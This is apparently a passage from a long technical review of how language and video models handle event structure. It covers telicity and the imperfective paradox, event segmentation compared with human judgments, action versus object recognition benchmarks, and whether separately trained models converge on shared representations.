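If a bus forces Ann to turn back halfway across the street, she was crossing the street but did not cross it. If the bus interrupts her morning run, she was running and she ran. The meaning of "cross the street" includes an outcome, reaching the other side, while "run" has no such outcome, so a model that misses the difference will treat unfinished events as finished.

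### Vendler's four classes

In 1957 the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted verbs into four classes according to how the situations they describe occupy time.

| Class | Example | Unfolds over time? | Natural end point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | know the way | No | No |
| Activity | run | Yes | No |
| Accomplishment | cross the street | Yes | Yes |
| Achievement | reach the summit | No, it happens at a moment | Yes |

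Linguists call a description telic if it includes a natural end point and atelic if it does not. The usual test is to add "in an hour" or "for an hour". Telic descriptions go with "in", as in "they built a shed in an hour", and atelic ones go with "for", as in "they ran for an hour". States behave like activities such as running, since people can know the way for years. Achievements go with "in", though "reached the summit in an hour" gives the time before the event rather than its length.

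Telicity, meaning whether a description gives an event an end point, depends on the whole phrase and not just the verb. "Ate an apple" is telic and goes with "in an hour", while "ate apples" is atelic and goes with "for an hour". The first half of eating apples already counts as eating apples, which is not true of eating an apple. A destination can also supply an end point, as in "ran to the station". The same event can fit both kinds of description. Someone who eats three apples at lunch has eaten apples, which is atelic, and has eaten three apples, which is telic.

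Speakers don't apply the test uniformly. Xia, Kordjamshidi and Ke (2026), in *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition*, note that some people accept "I ate an apple for an hour" when the speaker nibbled at the apple and never finished it. They also cite an experiment by Angeliek van Hout in which Dutch-speaking adults gave sentences with a bounded object, such as "a glass of milk", a telic reading about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for English-speaking adults.

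### Crossing and having crossed

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. With PROG for the "was …-ing" form and $\models$ for "entails",

$$\text{PROG}(\text{run})\models\text{run}\qquad\qquad \text{PROG}(\text{cross the street})\not\models\text{cross the street}$$

"Was running" entails "ran" because any reasonably long part of a run is itself a run. "Was crossing" does not entail "crossed" because a part of a crossing that stops short of the other side is not a crossing. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox, because "was crossing" seems to get its meaning from "cross" and yet can be true even if the walker never gets across.

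Dowty suggested that "Ann was crossing the street" is true if she reaches the other side in every possible world where events continue without interruption. But it's hard to say what counts as an interruption. If a bus is already heading for Ann when she steps off the kerb, it will hit her if events continue without interruption, but she is still crossing the street.

### Do language models treat unfinished events as finished?

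Early work mostly tested whether models could label sentences as telic or atelic. *Aspectuality Across Genre* (2020) predicted the labels from the contexts in which words occur, and found that telicity in English often correlates with tense, as in "I have left the building" and "I'm still walking". A classifier can therefore rely on tense without detecting an end point. The survey *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (2022) reports that BERT-style models predicted such labels well, but that it was unclear whether they captured the distinction itself. One study found that the models were highly confident whether or not they were right.

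*Temporal and Aspectual Entailment* (2019) had already examined inferences that depend on tense and aspect. For example, if Elizabeth "has gone" to Meryton, she is there now, but if she "went" there, she may have come back.

Xia and colleagues used GPT-2 to run the hour test on sentences from recorded conversations between children and adults. They added "in an hour" or "for an hour" to each sentence and compared GPT-2's average surprisal for the two versions. If the "for an hour" version was more surprising, they labelled the sentence telic. On 200 sentences that three linguists had also judged, the labels were right 70.5 per cent of the time. But the linguists had voted 154 of the 200 atelic, so calling every sentence atelic would have scored 77 per cent. The method found only 21 of the 46 telic sentences. The task is hard for people too, since the linguists were unanimous on just 43.5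 per cent of the sentences. A more lenient scoring raises GPT-2's figure to 87.5 per cent.

GPT-2 labeled the children's sentences, and a simple classifier could predict its labels perfectly from whether a word such as "a" or "the" followed the verb. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence of how children learn telicity, but it may equally reflect how GPT-2 assigns labels.

#### The unfinished gazebo

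In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) tested the entailment directly with 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs. They gave seven openly available models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a short text and a second sentence, and asked whether the second sentence was true, false or unknown.

| Text | Second sentence | Correct answer | Accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
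| A carpenter was building a gazebo | The carpenter built it | Unknown | 0–47% |
| The same, but a storm destroyed the frame | The carpenter built it | False | 3–47% |
| Athletes were running on a track | The athletes ran | True | 97–100% |
| The same, but it started to hail | The athletes ran | True | 85–98% |

The near-perfect scores for running mean little, because six of the seven models also accepted at least 94 per cent of sentences like "the carpenter built it" when the text mentioned no interruption. They seem to have accepted the past tense regardless of the verb. In the storm cases, "unknown" is a defensible answer, since the carpenter might have started again, and it accounts for some of the low scores. But the models answered "true", which is much harder to defend, in 46 to 75 per cent of these cases.

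Ma and Miyao then tried other instructions. A useful measure is how much more often a model accepts the past tense for activities than for accomplishments. For Llama 3.1, with no interruption in the text, the results were:

| Instructions | Accepts "ran" | Accepts "built" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge strictly from the text | 98% | 98% | 0 points |
| The same, with the linguistic rule explained | 99% | 45% | 54 points |
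| Reason about the end point first | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| First list three ways the event could fail | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

With the last set of instructions, Llama was right about 97 per cent of the gazebo cases, but only because it had started rejecting everything. Explaining the rule worked best for Llama but made no difference to one of the other models.

Larger models also did better. In the Qwen2.5 family, the difference was zero at 1.5 billion parameters, 44 points at 7 billion and 83 points at 32 billion, with no further gain at 72 billion. Ma and Miyao did not test the strongest models of 2026, which are likely to do better.

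Some of the correct answers are debatable. The telic verbs include "sweep" and "mop", and someone who was sweeping the floor when the phone rang has arguably swept, even if they didn't sweep the whole floor. Ma and Miyao took the answers from linguistic theory and did not ask people the same questions. *CoRE* (2025) points out that people also use world knowledge to decide whether an event was completed, so they too might assume that a carpenter finished the gazebo.

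Ma and Miyao suggest that the models represent the difference between "was building" and "built" but override it when answering questions. The evidence is weak because it comes from embeddings in BERT, which was not one of the models whose answers they tested, and from a correlation across just four groups of verbs.

*LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) reports that language models also have difficulty with related inferences in Chinese and Japanese, where the markers for a completed event have other, more common uses.

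Whether an event is over also affects how readers connect it to the next one. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) gives the example of a loud noise in a story. Readers are more likely to think Rob caused the noise if he "was washing" the dishes than if he "washed" them.

### How people divide a story or a film

Films and stories don't explicitly mark where each event ends. To find out where people perceive the boundaries, psychologists ask them to press a key whenever one meaningful unit ends and another begins. The instruction doesn't specify how large a unit should be. *Organisation of event files* points out that making tea can be one event or several, such as opening a cupboard, taking out a cup and filling the kettle.

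*Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (Michelmann, Norman and colleagues, 2023) used data from 205 people who had listened to a seven-and-a-half-minute story and pressed a key to mark event boundaries. They marked 26 boundaries on average, but one person marked 3 and another 86. Their presses still clustered around the same moments, and averaging them produced 19 consensus boundaries.

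To measure agreement, researchers commonly turn each person's marks into a list, with a 1 at every place they marked and a 0 everywhere else. They then correlate each list with the average of everyone else's. If people marked places at random, the correlations would be close to zero.

#### Boundaries where prediction fails

The leading explanation is event segmentation theory, which the psychologist Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues proposed in 2007. On this theory, people keep a mental model of the current event and use it to predict what comes next. Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale*, give the example of serving coffee. The model predicts that the guest will reach for the cup, but once the guest has taken it, the model's predictions start to fail. The viewer then switches to another model and experiences the switch as a boundary. *Predictive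 Event Segmentation and Representation with Neural Networks* (2022) describes how the theory explains small and large events. A mental model that tolerates only minor errors is replaced sooner, so its event is shorter.

*Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2023) tested the theory with GPT-2's predictions for three stories. The event boundaries people marked were associated with rises in Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a word changes the model's expectations about what follows, but not with high surprisal, which measures how improbable the word itself is. If a waiter brings a turquoise menu, "turquoise" is improbable, but the meal goes on as before. "The next morning" may be fairly predictable, yet it changes what is likely to come next.

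Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025) argue in *Prediction error is out of context* that the stability of the surroundings matters more than prediction error, at least for how people divide their memories into events. Someone who walks along a beach and into the city will remember two events. The walker could have predicted the city, so a failed prediction doesn't obviously explain the division.

### Language models' boundaries in stories

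Michelmann and colleagues gave GPT-3 a transcript of the same story and told it to copy the text, starting a new line for each event. It marked 23 boundaries. The published figures imply that the story had 94 sentence breaks and that 9 of GPT-3's boundaries matched the listeners' 19. Random placement would have matched between four and five on average.

They also report that GPT-3 was closer to the consensus than the average listener was. This claim depends on their measure, the share of sentence breaks at which two sets of event boundaries disagree. GPT-3 added 14 boundaries and missed 10, so it disagreed with the consensus at 24 of the 94 breaks, a distance of 0.255. The average listener's distance was 0.281. But a listener who marked no boundaries would have disagreed at only 19 breaks, a distance of 0.202. People and models that mark few boundaries therefore tend to get lower distances,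 while the listeners who marked dozens of small events get higher ones.

The correlation measure doesn't have this flaw. *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments* used it with 20 people who read three memoir chapters and marked the large events. GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0 each divided every chapter into events in 20 separate runs. The average of GPT-4's runs agreed with individual readers better than the other readers did when the randomness of its output was set low. LLaMA's average did not, and LLaMA marked more boundaries than people did.

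In a follow-up, 11 other people saw the chapters with marks at GPT-4's boundaries and in the middle of its events, all at the ends of sentences. They were confident that the marks at GPT-4's boundaries were event boundaries and undecided about the others. This is good evidence that GPT-4's divisions make sense to readers. However, the chapters come from a published book, and GPT-4's training data may have included the original paragraph breaks, which the researchers had removed. That would have given GPT-4 an advantage over the readers.

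### Prediction error in models of video

Nguyen and colleagues built a model based on Zacks's theory and trained it on 18 hours of recordings of people doing everyday activities such as making breakfast. It learned to predict the scene a third of a second ahead, using a separate small network for each kind of event, without labels for where events began or ended. A switch between networks counted as an event boundary.

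They compared two signals for when to consider a switch. One was prediction error, the distance between the predicted scene and the actual one. The other was uncertainty, which they measured by making 32 predictions with random parts of the network disabled and checking how much the predictions varied. The two signals can differ. *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events* describes someone cooking a hot dog over a fire, who knows that it will brown but not when it will start to burn. That person is uncertain before any prediction has failed.

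On three and a half hours of new recordings, both versions placed event boundaries close to where people did, and the one based on uncertainty came somewhat closer. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* compares the lengths of events for four of the films. Events averaged 21 seconds for 30 viewers, 25 seconds for the version based on error and 29 seconds for the one based on uncertainty.

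However, the model received the positions of the actor's joints and the names of nearby objects, partly from human annotators, so it did not have to extract them from pixels.

V-JEPA 2 works from pixels. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) measured its prediction error on films of magic tricks that people had rated for surprise. At the moments that surprised people, the error was no more informative than the amount of movement in the picture. This is only indirect evidence about event boundaries, since a magic trick is not one. Still, a model whose error mostly follows movement would be a poor guide to boundaries, because people can move a lot in the middle of an event and very little at its end.

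#### Finding boundaries without predicting anything

*Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding event boundaries in short clips that several people had already marked. One is to ask Gemini 2.5 Pro to list the boundaries. The other is a much simpler method that picks moments when the frames just before are alike, the frames just after are alike, and the two groups differ. Precision ($P$) is the share of a method's boundaries that match a person's, recall ($R$) is the share of the person's boundaries that the method finds, and F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$.

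| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 85.0% | 55.4% | 67.1% |
| Frame similarity alone | 68.7% | 75.1% | 71.7% |
| Frame similarity, then Gemini | 69.1% | 80.8% | 74.5% |

Gemini's boundaries were usually right, but it missed almost half of the ones people marked. The scoring was generous because it compared Gemini's boundaries with those of whichever annotator matched best.

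The simpler method makes no predictions and has no information about what anyone is doing, yet it had the higher F1 score. So a model can match many of the event boundaries people mark just by detecting changes in the picture, and a match is weak evidence that the model represents the events.

Gemini did better at judging candidate boundaries that another method had already found. On 100 of these from long recordings made with head-worn cameras, its rate of agreement with the majority of ten people was within the range of those people's own rates. It mostly disagreed with the majority where the people were divided.

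### A heap, a cloud and a wink

Where an event ends can depend on how people describe it, whereas a cup has the same outline whether they call it a cup or a present. If a woman slices bread for sandwiches, "cutting a slice" is over in seconds, "slicing the loaf" takes longer and "making lunch" longer still, although the viewer can see everything that happens. The annotators of the short clips were therefore told which level to mark, roughly one below the event that the whole clip shows. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* found that the wording that accompanies an animated map can affect how people divide it into events.

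Words can also pick out larger or smaller objects, such as a handle, a cup or a tea set. But a cup holds together, and Gentner's argument relies on this property. Lifting a cup shows what belongs to it, whereas there is no similar test for an event such as lunch.

A heap of sand fails the test because it runs through the fingers. It is also unclear which grains around its foot belong to it. Much as with events, the description matters. "Sand", like "run", sets no limit, since any part of the sand is sand, while "a heap" implies a limit without fixing where it is.

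From the ground, a cloud looks more like a cup, because people can point to it and trace its outline. A pilot flying into it finds only mist that gradually thickens. How sharp its edge looks depends more on the observer's distance than on the words used to describe it.

A wink has a clear start and end. The eyelid starts at rest, then closes and reopens in less than a second. Viewers would probably mark nearly the same start and end whether they called it a wink, a blink or a signal, even though only the person's intention makes it a wink. "She winked for a minute" describes a series of winks rather than one long wink.

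Objects tend to have clearer boundaries than events, but there are exceptions on both sides. A wink has a clear start and end because the eyelid is still before and after it, and a cup has clear edges because its parts move together, separately from the table. Heaps and clouds lack clear boundaries, as do many longer actions, such as making lunch. If a model recognises cups better than it recognises making lunch, this difference in boundaries may be part of the reason. A fairer test would compare cups with winks, or clouds with making lunch.

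## Recognising actions in images and video

In 2021 researchers began to measure how much worse image and video models are at recognising actions than objects. The models they tested early on were much worse at actions, but those models are now obsolete.

### The first tests, 2021 to 2023

In *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021) built SVO-Probes, a test in which a model has to decide whether a photograph matches a short English sentence. For a sentence about a girl lying on grass, the mismatched photographs show a puppy lying on grass, a girl sitting on grass or a girl lying on a beach. The test covers 421 verbs and has over 48,000 pairs. Matching and mismatched pairs count equally, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

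| | Subject differs | Verb differs | Object differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 67.0% | 60.8% | 73.4% |
| Best model | 73.5% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| Standard model, mismatched pairs only | 39.5% | 27.8% | 52.4% |

All seven models scored lowest on verbs. They also tended to judge pairs as matching, whether or not they were. The standard model accepted 94 per cent of the matching pairs, but also 72 per cent of the pairs with the wrong verb. Verbs were hardest whether the combination of words was rare or common in the training captions, so frequency does not explain the low verb scores. A lack of information in the photographs does not explain them either, because Hendricks and Nematzadeh kept a mismatched pair only if at least two of three people could tell that it didn't match.

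*PAXION* (Wang, Blume and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for video models called ActionBench. In one task, a model must choose which of two captions matches a clip, such as "Book falling like a rock" or "Book rising like a rock". In another, it must choose whether a caption matches a clip or the same clip played backwards. The clips come from Ego4D, which people filmed with head-worn cameras, and Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of everyday actions. The table gives the Ego4D score first, then the Something-Something V2 score.

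| | Verb or its opposite | Forwards or backwards |
|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 58.8%, 51.8% | 46.2%, 48.3% |
| CLIP-ViP | 49.3%, 70.2% | 55.0%, 53.6% |
| Singularity | 47.0%, 48.9% | 50.1%, 49.6% |
| People | 92%, 96% | 78%, 90% |

Apart from one score of 70 per cent, the three models did little better than guessing. All three did far better in a third task, which replaced the object in the caption. For example, InternVideo identified the falling object, with high confidence, as a book rather than a mobile phone.

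The comparison favours objects, though, because Wang and colleagues replaced each verb with its opposite but each object with a random one. Any frame is enough to tell a book from a phone, but it may not show whether a book is falling or rising. Replacing "book" with "notebook" would have been fairer. The near-chance scores on actions are still a real failure, since people found the same questions easy.

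### Why training favours objects

Most of these models learn by matching images or video clips to captions, and captions are a better guide to objects than to actions. In the virtual-kitchen recordings described earlier, the objects speakers named were in view about twice as often as the actions they named.

The matching task adds to the problem. In each training step the model receives a batch of clips and captions, and has to give each clip's own caption a higher score than the others. With a batch of 256, the loss for one clip is

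$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0}+\sum_{j=1}^{255}e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_0$ is the score of the right caption and $s_1,\dots,s_{255}$ are the scores of the captions that belong to other clips.

Suppose the clip shows two brown horses eating grass, and the other captions are about monks, dragons and skateboarders. A model that detects only the horses and the grass might give the right caption a score of 8 and all the others 0. Its loss is then 0.08, and learning what eating looks like would barely reduce it. If another caption described the two brown horses running on the grass, the model would also give that caption 8, and its loss would rise to 0.74. It could then reduce the loss only by distinguishing eating from running. But as Momeni, Caron and colleagues (2023) point out in *Verbs in Action*, a batch seldom contains two captions that share their nouns and differ in the verb.

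Even when the verb matters, a model may not need the movement, because a single frame, such as one showing a knife and a loaf, can be enough to guess the action. Zhu, Huang and Zhao (2026) add in *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* that the scene and main objects are present throughout a clip, whereas a small movement may occupy only a few frames, so the scene is easier to connect with the words. They found that training on more detailed descriptions of actions could backfire. The model wrote longer, more specific accounts that got the setting right but the action wrong, because it had learned what people usually do in such places.

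Captions from the web make this worse because many fit their pictures only roughly, which teaches a model to accept a rough fit. When Hendricks and Nematzadeh trained their standard model on a smaller set of captions that people had written for the purpose, it rejected 55.5 per cent of the wrong verbs, up from 27.8 per cent, and 73.4 per cent of the wrong objects, up from 52.4 per cent. Better captions therefore narrowed the gap between verbs and objects but did not close it.

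### Kinetics and Something-Something V2

Kinetics, a standard dataset for action recognition, has 400 labels in its best-known version. Many name an object as well as an action, such as "brushing hair" and "braiding hair". A model that detects hair can therefore rule out most of the other labels. In Momeni and colleagues' comparison, CLIP, which learned from captioned still images and had no training on video, chose the right label for 48.9 per cent of the clips, compared with the 0.25 per cent expected from guessing.

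The labels in Something-Something V2 don't name the object, as in "something falling like a rock". The falling object may be a book in one clip and a shoe in another, and a book may also appear in clips of lifting, pushing or turning over. Recognising the book therefore does little to identify the label. Many labels also have an opposite, and only the order of the frames distinguishes the two. The dataset also has captions that name the objects. Wang and colleagues treat matching clips to these captions as a test of object recognition, and matching clips to the labels without object names as a test of action recognition.

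Something-Something V2 is the stricter test, but the objects in its videos still give some clues about the action. People tear paper more often than cups, so a video that shows paper is more likely to show tearing.

A model can often score well on a video benchmark, even a newer one, while ignoring the order of events. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks by trying to answer the questions with part of the evidence missing. On 35 of them, methods that used no frames at all scored close to a model with the full video. On the 51 where the audit also shuffled the frames, models kept a median of 96 per cent of their accuracy. They kept more than 90 per cent on six of 15 benchmarks whose developers claimed to test reasoning about time.

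### Wrong verbs and reversed clips

Writing the missing captions might fix the problem in the horse example. Momeni and colleagues had a language model rewrite each training caption with a different verb and the same nouns, then trained a model based on CLIP to reject the rewritten captions. They tested it on videos with five captions each. CLIP itself had scored 91.1 per cent when the four wrong captions came from other videos, but only 64.1 per cent when one of them was the right caption with its verb changed.

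| Training | Score with a wrong-verb caption among the five |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matching | 69.9% |
| Captions with the verb replaced by its opposite | 72.4% |
| Captions with a random verb | 73.6% |
| Captions rewritten by a language model | 78.0% |

Further changes to the training raised the score to 80.5 per cent. Random verbs probably helped less because they often produce nonsense, such as "a man jumping his face", which a model can reject without using the video.

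As a side effect, the method teaches the model to avoid verbs that appear mostly in wrong captions. "Curling hair" appeared in wrong captions 78 times as often as in right ones, and "brushing hair" only 12 times as often, so the model came to label more clips of curling as brushing than as curling. Momeni and colleagues corrected this by using each verb phrase in as many rewritten captions as original ones.

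The rewritten captions raised the score on the verb test by 8.1 points and on Kinetics by 0.2. Some of the difference may be because Kinetics uses short labels instead of sentences, but the result would also fit with Kinetics seldom requiring a model to tell one verb from another.

Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to the order of frames. They added a small trainable module to each of their three models and left the original weights unchanged. They trained the module to score the right caption above one with the opposite verb, and the original clip above the same clip played backwards. They used only clips that looked different at the beginning and the end, because actions such as stirring look much the same in both directions. InternVideo's average over the action tasks rose from 51.3 to 85.9 per cent, close to the 89 per cent that people scored. Training on the same clips with ordinary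 matching raised it only to 67.7 per cent. The other two models improved less, to 75.4 and 73.5 per cent.

These gains come from training on almost exactly what the test measures, using clips from the same collections. They still show that the weakness was not inherent in the task.

Zhu and colleagues instead spliced each action clip among unrelated background clips and trained a model to describe only the action, so most of what was on screen no longer predicted the description. Together with other training, this raised the average score on MotionBench, a test of fine-grained movement, by 3 points.

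### Learning from video without captions

V-JEPA 2 and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, first train on video without captions. They learn to predict hidden parts of a clip, which depend on how things move, so the training rewards the models for representing change.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares the embeddings of clips from Something-Something V2 with those of the same clips reversed. Reversal changed V-JEPA 2's embeddings the most, with an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the two versions. The average was 0.58 for the newer V-JEPA 2.1, 0.62 for VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels, and 0.85 for VideoPrism, which learns partly from text.

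A video encoder needs a language model to answer questions, and developers usually train the combined system on captions and questions. *V-JEPA-LM* traces what happens to information about speed as it passes through such a system. Each test item shows two copies of a clip, and the model must classify one as faster than, slower than or the same speed as the other. Guessing would score 33 per cent. The researchers trained probes on successive stages of the system, then compared the probes' results with the system's answers.

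| Stage | Trained on captions and questions | Trained on altered clips as well |
|---|---|---|
| Video encoder | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Link to the language model | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Inside the language model | 47–54% | up to 96.5% |
| The answer itself | 33.7% | 92.8% |

With ordinary training, the speed could be read from the encoder and reached the language model, but the model's answers did not depend on it. Captions rarely mention speed, so training had not required the model to use it.

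The second column shows the effect of adding clips that the researchers had reversed, mirrored, sped up or cut short, with questions whose answers followed from the change. The original and altered clips show the same people and objects, so the model cannot answer by recognising those alone. These examples made up about 6 per cent of the training data. The test used speed ratios that had not appeared in training, so the model had not memorised them.

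The same experiment separates the effect of the encoder from the effect of the training. The figures below are for questions from existing benchmarks, after 8,000 training steps.

| Encoder | Altered clips in training | Speed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | No | 34.0% | 39.9% |
| SigLIP | Yes | 45.4% | 40.0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | No | 32.4% | 59.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Yes | 65.3% | 63.3% |

Recognising direction depended almost entirely on the encoder. SigLIP processes frames one at a time, and the altered clips did not improve its recognition of direction. Recognising speed required both a suitable encoder and suitable training.

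### Motion tests in 2026

In 2023, the models tested on ActionBench scored at about chance level. ByteDance released the *Seed2.0* family of models in February 2026 and reported scores for its own models and two of Google's on three newer tests of movement and change over time.

| | TOMATO | MotionBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Lite (April version) | 72.5 | 72.4 | 80.4 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 59.9 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
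| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.8 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.8 | 68.9 | 69.6 |

The February version of Seed2.0 Lite scored 57.3 on TOMATO, so the model gained 15 points in about ten weeks. Scores depend a good deal on who runs the test. *WeMM-Video* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash at 45.9 on TOMATO, 15 points below ByteDance's figure for the same model, so small differences between rows mean little.

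ByteDance gives no human scores for these tests, but two other benchmarks do, with opposite results. In *HumanMoveVQA* (2026), which is about how people move in videos, Gemini 3 Flash was the best proprietary model. It scored 44 per cent on questions about time, where people scored 95 per cent on a sample, and 30 per cent on questions that involve comparison, where people scored 79 per cent. When given only the text of the comparison questions, it scored slightly higher, at 33 per cent. However, the model received only two frames per second, so a quick movement could fall between frames.

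Song and colleagues tested stronger systems on 840 questions from 76 of the benchmarks they had audited. None of their shortcuts had worked on these questions. They let several models use software to extract frames, crop them and zoom in.

| | All questions | Questions about time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | 77.2% |
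| Human volunteers | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| Best openly available model | 19.0% | 21.0% |

The best models of 2026 answer hard questions about video, including questions about time, better than volunteers do. The openly available models had no such software, and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8 per cent without it. These questions also cover much more than fine movement, so the results don't show that GPT-6 Astra would match people on *HumanMoveVQA*.

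Models still seem to be weak at handling fine movement. When Song and colleagues classified the mistakes of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 76 benchmarks, fine-grained action was the most common kind on 27 of them, and spatial relations on 13. This may be because some benchmarks have more questions about actions. But *MotionAtlas* (2026) reports that even the best proprietary models left out much of the detail in free descriptions of how a chosen person or thing moved.

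#### Demolition or construction?

Some models still misinterpret reversed clips. In an example from *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026), a time-lapse film of a building site was played backwards, so that the building came down, but models described it as "being constructed". The models handled many reversed clips correctly, but when they made mistakes, six of the seven tested tended to err towards the original direction of the event. *ArrowGEV* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, still located "opening a door" in a clip that had been reversed to show a door closing.

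People have a similar bias towards assuming that a clip is playing forwards. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) describes an experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second clips in both directions and judged which way each was playing. They misjudged 39 per cent of the reversed clips and 9 per cent of the others. They did worst on back-and-forth movements, which look much the same either way. The assumption is sensible, since videos nearly always play forwards. The mistake about the building site is different, though, because a viewer can report that the building is coming down without noticing that the clip is reversed.

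### Is the gap about actions?

Models' difficulty with actions may come mostly from their training captions and benchmarks rather than from actions themselves. If captions describe actions poorly and models can score well on benchmarks by guessing from the background, then a model with better captions and better tests might recognise pouring as easily as it recognises cups.

Objects are easy for models to recognise partly because the wrong answers in tests are usually very different from the right ones. The older results support this more than the published conclusions suggest. Hendricks and Nematzadeh also tried their models on an earlier test called FOIL, which changes one noun in a caption to a similar one, such as "dog" to "cat". The model trained on the cleaner captions rejected 49 per cent of these wrong nouns, compared with 55.5 per cent of the wrong verbs in SVO-Probes. The two tests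 use different pictures and captions, so this doesn't show that nouns are harder. In SVO-Probes, the models did worse on verbs even though the wrong verbs and wrong objects were about equally close to the right ones, judging by word embeddings, but words with very different embeddings can still name things that look alike.

Recognising actions in still images is no longer much of a problem either. *CV-Probes* (Benova, Gregor and Gatt, 2024) pairs photographs such as one of a woman begging in the street and one of a woman sitting in the street with a cup in her hand. A model must accept "begs" only for the first. On a score that combines all the matching and mismatched pairs of image and text, GPT-4o reached 88.5 and people 91.3, while FLAVA, a model from 2022, scored 36.4.

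#### Same objects, different actions

A better test of the objection is to keep the objects the same and vary the action. *InstrAction* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with cooking videos. In one task, a model chooses among ten captions that mention the same ingredients but differ in the verb, such as whisking or cracking eggs. Models without special training scored between 7 and 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

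Captions account for much of that failure. ViCLIP, a video model that learned by matching clips to text, rose from 14.7 to 40.7 per cent after training that included captions with the wrong verb. Some of this gain may come from learning to spot captions written by a language model, since the same procedure produced the wrong answers in training and in the test. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a version of their own system on captions with the steps in the wrong order rather than the wrong verb. It scored 28.1 per cent, so roughly half of the improvement remains without that help. The right answers are also imperfect, because they come from what cooks said while filming, which doesn't always match what they were doing.

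Another of their tests avoids artificial captions. It sorts 16,326 real clips into 120 groups that share a main object, and a model has to match clips to captions within each group. VideoPrism ranked the right match first 31 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent for guessing. So at least one model picks up a good deal of information from these clips beyond the main object, but that information could be about other objects, such as a whisk beside the eggs, because these can still vary within a group.

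Reversing a clip or changing its speed controls for the scene much more tightly, and here better training data did not remove the difference between encoders. After training on the same altered clips, the system with V-JEPA scored 98.7 per cent on unfamiliar speed ratios, while the one with SigLIP scored 55.7 per cent. An encoder that processes each frame separately can represent a cup fully from one frame, but the language model then has to work out speed by comparing frames. Changing the captions cannot remove this difference, because it arises from the fact that actions take time.

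Even with the altered clips, the 4-billion-parameter version of *V-JEPA-LM* answered correctly for both a natural clip and its reversal only 47.7 per cent of the time. No open model of similar size exceeded 35.4 per cent.

None of these experiments compares objects and actions under the same conditions. A fair test would ask about both using the same clips and similar wrong answers, such as "notebook" for "book" and "lowering" for "dropping". The clips would need enough frames per second to distinguish lowering from dropping, and researchers would need to confirm that people find both kinds of question equally hard. If GPT-6 Astra or a similar model then did worse on the verbs, neither the captions in the test nor the choice of wrong answers could explain it.

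## Do separately trained models agree about actions?

A video encoder and a language model could both recognise pouring reliably but differ in which other actions they represent as similar to it. Researchers want to know whether models trained separately on different kinds of data develop more similar representations as they improve. Most of the evidence comes from photographs and captions, but since 2025 a few studies have used video, robot policies or the names of actions.

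### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that capable models are converging on a shared representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. In outline, the argument is:

1. Pictures, text and other data are different records of one world.
2. To do well on many tasks, a model has to represent the structure of that world, and the more tasks it does well, the fewer representations will serve.
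3. So models that learn from different records will represent things more and more alike as they become more capable.

The main evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, they increasingly agree about which items are close together.

The first premise is less secure for actions than for objects. A photograph of a hand on a half-open door could show the door being opened or closed, while a caption usually mentions only one. Gentner's relational relativity also raises a doubt about the second premise. Two models could represent everything in a film of a fox and a rabbit, yet one could group it with films of pursuit and the other with films of escape.

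*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measured agreement may reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality. It draws on the disjunction problem, an old difficulty for theories of representation. If a model responds the same way to chasing and to fleeing, the response alone doesn't show whether the model represents chasing, fleeing or either one. Two models with the same ambiguous response would still count as agreeing.

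### Mutual nearest neighbours

Most of these studies measure agreement by mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, the researcher finds the $k$ closest other items in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. If there are $n$ items, and item $i$ has $s_i$ neighbours on both lists, the score is

$$A=\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_n}{kn}$$

Here is an invented example with five clips and $k=2$. The video encoder receives the clips and the language model receives their captions.

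| Clip | Neighbours in the video encoder | Neighbours in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| slicing bread | buttering bread, chopping onions | buttering bread, chopping onions | 2 |
| buttering bread | slicing bread, stirring tea | slicing bread, pouring tea | 1 |
| chopping onions | slicing bread, stirring tea | slicing bread, buttering bread | 1 |
| pouring tea | stirring tea, buttering bread | stirring tea, buttering bread | 2 |
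| stirring tea | pouring tea, chopping onions | pouring tea, buttering bread | 1 |

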